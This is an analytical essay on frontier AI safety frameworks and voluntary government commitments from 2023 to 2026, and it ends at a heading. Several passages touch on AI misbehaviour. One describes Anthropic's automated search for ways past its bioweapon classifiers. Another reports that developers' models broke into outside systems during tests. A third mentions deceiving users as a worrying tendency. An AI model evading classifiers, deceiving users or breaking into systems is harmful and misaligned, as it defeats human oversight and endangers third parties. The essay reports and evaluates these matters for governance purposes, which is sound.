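The process starts with a capability threshold. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses a separate threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Keeping this baseline fixed matters because a developer that compared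 each model only with the previous one might never find a significant increase in danger.

Developers then test whether a model has crossed the threshold. They may ask experts to question the model about each step of making a weapon, or compare volunteers who plan a task using the model with others who have only the internet. Anthropic's first policy specified its tests in advance. The company dropped that requirement in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often, and it now writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. It can therefore use better tests as they appear, but outsiders don't know beforehand what result would count as crossing the threshold.

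Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and replies for dangerous content. Anthropic can exempt trusted users from the classifiers, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them. It also protects the model against theft.

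To measure how well it tests these protections, Anthropic built an automated system to search for ways past its biological weapons classifiers and compared the results with those of the outsiders it had paid between April and September 2026. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the system met the company's goal of matching or exceeding all the outsiders combined.

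The policy also recommends that all AI developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it. For novel weapons, it promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, while recommending that the industry be able to resist well-resourced attackers.

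Anthropic's staff assess the risks and colleagues criticise the draft assessment, but the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only when it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already create.

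Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. It may remove sensitive passages from the public version but must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees see the full text. An outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the removed passages prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions. Crossing a biological weapons threshold doesn't by itself require a review, although the Trust can request one.

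Under the policy's amendment clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it does not have to give advance notice or get consent from anyone outside the company. It has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, including one in May that revised the threshold for novel weapons.

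### A threshold that depends on a forecast

A biological weapons threshold concerns what a single model can do, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can also depend on a trend across models, which leaves more to the company's judgement. It is met if AI progresses twice as fast as would be expected without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

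In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which examined the private version of that report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models in use on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

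On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. Zinner notes that the company didn't say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. Acting on a forecast reduces the risk of responding too late, but it makes the decision harder for anyone else to check. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige the company to pause.

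### The texts in late 2026

The latest documents from six large developers differ in form as well as strictness.

| Company | Latest text | Central rule | How the text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Maintain or improve named protections and publish regular risk reports | Board approves after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Do not deploy a highly capable model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Leadership decides on the advice of a staff group |
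| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | An internal body approves a safety case before broad deployment | Company revises it; four versions in two years |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Apply listed measures if the company can't mitigate a critical risk | Company reviews it at least once a year |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | Evaluate and mitigate three kinds of risky model behaviour | Company plans continuous review |
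| Microsoft | Draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, September 2026 | Models put human control first and accept shutdown | Company plans a revision to guide development from 2027 |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a staff advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had just found evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level of danger for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, confirmed that Astra had reached that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards before release.

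According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before the company deploys a model widely. A safety case is a documented argument that the model is safe enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the latest version's new capability levels and stricter security standard but calls its governance section thin and its outside accountability limited. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate".

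xAI (2026) sorts model behaviour into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, such as finding security flaws.

Microsoft already had a frontier safety framework when it published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must fail a task that it could complete only by working around the rules. The code consists of instructions for models, whereas most of a safety framework concerns the company's decisions. It will change a model's behavior only if Microsoft succeeds in training the model to follow it, and the company had not yet used the draft in training.

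None of these companies needs outside permission to change its safety rules. They do consult outsiders on particular questions, for example by hiring testers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities. METR had unusually extensive access to Anthropic's data and published its disagreement with the company, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose the removal and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

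In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider practices, including some that no law requires. xAI (2025) used a single framework, which it said complied with the Californian law.

### What happens if a rival does less

Anthropic justified rewriting its safety policy in February 2026 with an argument similar to the two-developer example, in which a careful company loses ground to a careless one. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

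This argument may be right, but every developer can consider itself one of the careful ones, and if they all continue for that reason, nobody pauses. The change also affected how much others could rely on Anthropic. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original promise.

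Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

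OpenAI's clause, by contrast, allows it to relax a requirement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed and that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had made an announcement, but they would rely largely on the company's own analysis to judge whether it had met the other conditions.

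A safety rule can also depend on rivals in a less obvious way. Meta's first framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a competitor had released an equally helpful model, Meta's model could no longer meet that condition. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it with whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which depends less on what others have released.

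Competition may also improve safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who chose the company for a particular safety practice to tell the firms they turned down why. He writes that those firms almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He has an incentive to believe this, and an interested firm may still decide that the practice costs too much. But the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce and can easily change employers.

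### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers can discuss shared practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and on what a safety framework should contain, and it helped set up a fund for independent safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

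Such exchanges could help developers apply the clauses in their safety rules that concern rivals. Anthropic, for example, can't apply its own without evidence of what competitors' models can do and how well they are protected. But the Forum has much less power than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It doesn't grade its members' safety or stop them from releasing a model, and an agreement among members to delay their products might breach antitrust law.

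### Which promises outsiders can check

An outsider can check whether a company has kept a promise if they can see whether the condition for acting has occurred and whether the company then acted. One example is "We will not deploy the model unless an outside laboratory has published its test results." A promise to "consider outside testing" doesn't meet this standard, because thinking about it briefly would be enough to keep it.

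Most real promises fall between these two. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained the word "unless", but the condition was that safeguards would keep risks below "acceptable levels". Anyone can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but only Anthropic decides what level of risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of OpenAI's 2025 text, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally didn't specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

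Small changes in wording can greatly weaken a commitment. Meta's earlier framework stated that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and apply a list of measures. The corresponding sentence in the 2026 version mentions only the measures, with no plain promise to stop. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new framework as more rigorous, which it may be in other respects. In August 2025, xAI (2025) listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which would be true even if it used none of them.

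Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it may change them. But one of them had a target date of 1 January 2027 and a stated measure of success, so readers could easily check whether the company had met it.

Precise rules also expose small failures. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company admitted that it once finished three days late (Anthropic 2026). It responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that haste had made the tests worse. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, but it judged the risk to be low. Such an omission is generally more serious than a short delay, though, because it can make a dangerous model look safe, and outsiders could not have detected it from the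 dates alone.

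## How governments turned company promises into policy

Since 2023, governments have based much of their frontier AI policy on what companies were already doing. Usually, a few developers adopt a practice, such as red-teaming, and officials who lack the technical staff to design rules themselves invite those developers to a meeting. The two sides agree on a text that largely describes the existing practice, and other governments then borrow from it.

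The UK government created a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 to build its own expertise. When Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, the responsible department employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI, according to the taskforce's first progress report.

Six months before the White House commitments, the US standards agency NIST released the government's own voluntary guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Under it, a company assigns responsibility for risks ("govern"), works out where they arise ("map"), tests for them ("measure") and acts on the results ("manage"). But it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and NIST doesn't certify that anyone follows it. The framework gave officials terms for discussing risk but didn't specify what a developer should do before releasing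 a model.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House held another meeting, on cybersecurity threats, at the companies' request. Officials may also have had political reasons to prefer promises to a law. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew (2023) that officials might have felt "stymied by the split Congress" and wanted to look as if they were doing something.

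The companies agreed to eight promises, which the White House grouped under safety, security and trust:

1. Red-team new models, using both their own staff and outside experts.
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to run a copy of a model, against hackers and disloyal employees.
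4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for users to tell that audio or visual content is AI-generated.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and what it is suitable for.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

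Much of this, including internal red-teaming, was already normal practice, and *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggests that the companies may already have been following most of the list. In the third promise, the companies agreed to guard some of their most valuable property, and in the eighth, to build products that many of them hoped to sell.

The fifth promise required more new work. Companies had to mark AI-generated sound and images and provide tools for checking whether their own systems had produced a given file. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the promise didn't cover text. A company could therefore leave AI-written articles or messages unmarked.

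Ee and O'Brien also note that the promises don't specify how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could discover in testing that its model gave useful help with a weapon, release the model anyway, and still keep the first promise. The sixth promise would oblige it to report on its safety tests, but it could leave out details about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible because a detailed account might help an attacker, but it could also leave the public with the least information about the most important tests.

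Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

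Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR (2023) that newcomers "don't have a say" in such agreements. The companies that joined in September did accept the same eight promises as the first seven companies, but the promises were too loose to burden them much.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that built on the commitments. It made part of the first promise mandatory by requiring developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, which ended this requirement.

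The commitments had no legal force, so Trump had no need to revoke them. They may still apply, because under their wording they last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that the European Union's AI Act or California's Senate Bill 53 has already released it from some of its promises. That would be hard to disprove, and the administration that received the promises is no longer in office.

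The White House had consulted 20 other governments while developing the commitments, including those of Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each of the four later sponsored its own voluntary text or led work on an international one.

### Britain and the Bletchley summit

Britain had already chosen a light approach in March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government published a "pro-innovation" white paper with five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. The government asked existing regulators, such as the data protection authority, to apply these principles in their own fields. It did not propose a new regulator or, at first, any new legal duties.

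UK ministers later reported in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's response to a public consultation, that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported this approach. Their support is weak evidence of its merits, because companies have an obvious reason to welcome a policy that requires little of them.

The white paper left a gap in the oversight of frontier models. A financial regulator can supervise a bank's use of AI, but a frontier model can help with banking, medicine and computer hacking, and its developer makes many of the important safety decisions before anyone has a particular use in mind. To fill this gap, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading companies in September 2023 to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park.

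The UK government asked companies about nine areas. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which accompanied the companies' answers, traces six of them to promises that seven leading companies had made to the White House in July. The government added monitoring for misuse, checks on training data and "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what safeguards a more capable model will need. It eventually published answers from the same seven companies, with Google DeepMind answering for Google.

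Officials wrote that nobody should read the paper as "government policy that must be enacted" and described it as a potential menu for companies. But it still outlined what a good safety policy might contain, which made it easier for outsiders to compare developers' responses. A company that left out an area could have expected to be asked why.

At the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, which went further than publishing a policy. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute gave Britain the technical staff it had lacked, but it could examine an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. When Computer Weekly asked the government whether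 voluntary commitments were enough and when mandatory ones would follow, a spokesperson said the agreements "speak for themselves".

### Canada and the G7

Canada launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. It covers six areas, including safety, fairness and human oversight, and places more duties on companies that offer a system to the public. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, publicly refused to support it.

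Like the White House, the Canadian government presented its code as a temporary measure, to last until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. In both countries, the voluntary promises outlasted the plan to replace them with a law.

On 30 October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan led the talks, which it called the Hiroshima Process. The code lists eleven actions, and eight of them closely match the White House promises, including rewards for people who report flaws and the use of AI to address the world's greatest challenges. The other three concern technical standards, companies' internal risk management policies, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property in training.

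Unlike the White House commitments, the G7 code has a public reporting scheme. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy democracies, launched it in February 2025. Companies answer a standard set of questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

Standard questions make it easier to compare companies and to notice a vague reply. But the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, and a company that would look bad can decline to take part. The scheme therefore helps most with companies that already intend to be open.

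### The capability threshold, from Anthropic to Seoul

Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards are the clearest example of a company practice becoming international policy. Anthropic published a policy containing such thresholds on 19 September 2023. The British paper recommended them five weeks later, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set them.

Anthropic drew the idea partly from others. It credited a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano was developing with ARC Evals (now METR), and also cited "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. Christiano was also advising Britain's taskforce at the time. The officials who asked companies about responsible capability scaling had got the idea from some of the people who helped develop it.

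The UK government and Anthropic then cited each other in support. In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, UK officials described capability scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action", although only Anthropic had published a full policy of this kind at the time. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its published reply to the government, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the government's support and hoped that all frontier developers would adopt such policies. Anthropic had sent its answers on 5 October, three weeks before the government's paper appeared, according to the company's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*.

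The wording changed as the idea travelled.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | UK paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "capability thresholds" | "risk thresholds" | "thresholds at which severe risks" become "intolerable" |
| What the threshold measures | What a model can do | How much risk a company will accept | Capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or other factors |
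| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause scaling or delay deployment | Make preparations to pause | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy |
| Status | One company's promise | Suggestions for companies | Joint promise by 16 companies |

The change from capability to risk can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model can teach a novice to grow a dangerous virus, but its developer has added a filter that blocks almost all such requests. The model has crossed a capability threshold, because its ability is the same with or without the filter. Its developer might still conclude that it was below a risk threshold, because few people could make use of that ability. A risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but it is harder to apply, because the developer must estimate how well the filter will work against people who haven't yet tried to defeat it.

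British officials asked for more precision than companies later promised at Seoul. They wanted thresholds based on testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed one. They admitted that testing methods probably weren't yet good enough to allow this for every risk. They also suggested that a company notify the government when a model crossed a threshold, and again before releasing the model.

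The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has only a weaker version of each. It should be "possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text doesn't specify who should be able to do so. If companies can't publish some details, they promise to share them with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

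The Seoul commitments, however, are firmer than the British paper about what follows a breach. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. This is close to Anthropic's original promise to pause, except that each company chooses the threshold. A company could easily keep the promise by setting its threshold for "intolerable" risk so high that none of its models ever reached it.

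The Seoul commitments also repeat the White House promises. One paragraph lists all eight in order, often word for word, and calls them "current best practices", which implies they were already established, although companies had made the promises less than a year before. But the paragraph leaves out the original references to bias, discrimination and privacy, and the Seoul text has no clause ending the commitments once regulation takes effect.

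Nine of the Seoul companies had already made the White House promises: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, xAI from the United States, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A voluntary text could include a Chinese company even though China did not sign the summit's main political declaration, reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

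The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anthropic had already written such a policy for itself, and governments now expected its competitors to do the same.

### New governments, new purposes

Governments that cared much less about catastrophic risk kept the voluntary approach. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to win a technological race with China and treats regulation largely as an obstacle. Yet it recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. In September 2026 the administration signed its own voluntary accord with six companies.

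The plan also calls on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. An administration can order such a change without Congress's approval because the framework isn't law. The framework can therefore remain in use under a new government but lose some of what its original supporters valued.

In Britain, the Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to create those rules. It renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security, and the institute continued to test models with the companies' cooperation.

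Japan put its voluntary approach into a statute. The AI Promotion Act, which Parliament passed in May 2025, requires the government to adopt a national AI plan and companies to cooperate with government measures. Officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but the act contains no fines. The main sanction is public embarrassment, which may have some influence on companies that depend on good relations with the government.

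Singapore relies on guidance and tools. In 2019 it published a general framework for companies using AI, followed by one for generative AI in 2024 and one in January 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It also offers AI Verify, free software that companies can use to test their systems against a set of principles. Such software makes compliance cheaper, which matters most for small companies, but companies can keep poor results private.

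In March 2024 India's technology ministry told companies to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. It dropped the requirement within two weeks, after protests from start-ups and investors. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law for now. They recommend voluntary measures and include "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles.

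These governments have different aims, but company promises suit them all because they are quick to obtain and need no legislative vote. A minister worried about biological weapons can ask companies to test whether their models could help someone build one, and a successor worried about China can use that concern to justify the same tests. Governments' continued use of the voluntary approach is therefore weak evidence that it works, because they would have much the same reasons to keep it if it did nothing.

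### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text, a set of 10 principles for human-centred AI, appeared on 4 December 2026. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September and asked them to consider what principles should guide the technology. Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants. The participants came from companies including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

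The ten principles describe AI as essential to human progress and call for it to serve people and the environment. Under the principles, caution at the frontier is common sense, nobody should have unaccountable power over AI, and humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply to both the physical and digital worlds. They also call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", to create more fulfilling work and to widen access to education, with its benefits and burdens shared fairly.

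The British government had a limited role. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attended the September meeting (ABC News, *The king and AI*, 2026), and Prime Minister Andy Burnham went to the Buckingham Palace reception where Ditchley published the principles (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). Some contributors came from government. But the King convened the talks and Ditchley ran them, and neither makes government policy. LaCasse's headline, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, therefore overstates the state's role.

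It isn't clear that the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories, and adds that it is unclear how binding the principles are. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity, refers to contributors and participants in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), and says the principles aim to help people judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

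The principles require less than the Seoul commitments did and resemble the lists of values that companies adopted before 2023. They set no threshold for "prudence", so a developer that released a model after a week of testing could call itself as prudent as one that tested for six months. The talks may still have been useful because they brought together people who disagree about whether to slow AI development. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

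Burnham's plan is more ambitious. Four days before the reception, he told a parliamentary committee that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI. He wants leaders to ratify it in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). He hadn't decided whether the agreement would bind companies or consist of further promises.

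### How dominant is the voluntary approach?

Wang and colleagues, who scored companies' compliance with the White House commitments, call voluntary commitments "central to international AI governance". Whether self-regulation is also the dominant approach depends on what one counts. The table shows the main rules for developers of advanced AI at the end of 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Voluntary | Binding | Main reliance |
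|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST framework, 2026 White House accord, model testing with federal agencies | General federal law; state laws such as California's | Voluntary at federal level |
| United Kingdom | Seoul commitments, testing by the AI Security Institute | General law, which existing regulators enforce | Voluntary |
| Canada | 2023 code | General law, including on privacy | Voluntary |
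| Japan | G7 code, government guidelines | AI Promotion Act, without fines | Voluntary |
| Singapore | Model frameworks, AI Verify | General law, including on data protection | Voluntary |
| India | 2025 guidelines | General law; labels for AI-generated content | Voluntary |
| European Union | Code of practice that helps companies show compliance | AI Act, with fines | Binding |
| China | Industry safety commitments | Security assessments and registration for many public services; labels for AI-generated content | Binding |
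| South Korea | Seoul commitments | AI Basic Act, with a grace period for fines | Binding |

Six of these nine rely mainly on voluntary rules for the most capable models, including the United States, where most frontier developers are based. But developers must also follow the laws of other places where they offer their models. An American company that offers its model in Europe, for example, must obey the EU's AI Act there regardless of US policy.

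The EU act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies still shape much of the detail through the code of practice, so the European system is closer to co-regulation than to detailed regulation by an agency.

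South Korea's law looks similar but puts much less pressure on developers. The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation to manage safety risks. The highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is very little for a large developer, and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The act gives officials a legal basis for asking questions, but developers probably still worry more about their reputations than about the fine.

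China has binding rules, under which a company may need to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers a chatbot to the public. But these rules were written mainly to control content and protect public order. Although the government has extensive control over companies, it has left catastrophic risks from frontier models partly to voluntary commitments by the companies themselves. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments through an industry alliance.

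Voluntary self-regulation can therefore fairly be called "dominant" in how most of these governments handle catastrophic risks from frontier models. But the term doesn't fit the legal position of the largest developers, which face binding duties that their own national government has not imposed, because they sell in Europe and often operate in California.

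## The White House accord of 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration invited frontier AI developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. In September it signed a voluntary accord with six frontier developers on how they would control and audit their own models.

### The June executive order

The invitation came in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at tasks such as hacking, and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

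Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers can use equally capable models.

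The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access to a model two days before its partners received it would still comply. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) described the expected period as at least 30 days before public release, which would be much stricter.

The order's definition of a covered model depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. They can warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay the release and explicitly rules out being read as authority for compulsory licences or permits. BBB National Programs adds that the order contains no safe harbour, which would protect participating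 companies from later legal action. Developers therefore have little legal incentive to take part.

Trump had planned to sign a version of the order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls the final text "scaled-back". But Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions "nearly identical", so it is unclear whether the delay weakened the order.

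### Export controls and an unpublished framework

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took compulsory action under export controls, the laws that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, because officials were worried about the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. BBB National Programs describes a dispute over access to the models, and notes that Politico was reporting by 15 June that the government might soon modify its action.

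A developer that has seen the government use export controls this way may hesitate to refuse a voluntary review, so the controls can act as a legal backstop. But under co-regulation a company can usually find out what it must do to avoid a penalty, whereas under the June order a developer could cooperate fully with the review and still face export controls.

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days later, officials met representatives of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss the framework. Several developers had already disclosed that summer that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. SiliconANGLE reported that there was no plan to publish the details of the framework. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had hoped for a "clear, credible, national framework" with defined criteria and timelines. Chris McGuire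 of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

A framework that is both secret and voluntary is worse than one that is only secret or only voluntary, because neither the public nor the government can put much pressure on a company that ignores it. Journalists and customers can at least ask why a company hasn't joined a public voluntary framework, and officials can enforce a secret compulsory one. There is a good case for keeping the test itself classified, because the questions might help attackers, and developers could train their models to get particular results. That case is much weaker for basic facts such as how a review starts and who may see the results.

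On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some passages for security reasons. But they argued that early access to powerful models could give the government the power to restrict the public's access, and that the public should know how it would use that power. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while working on AI legislation.

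### The accord and its two names

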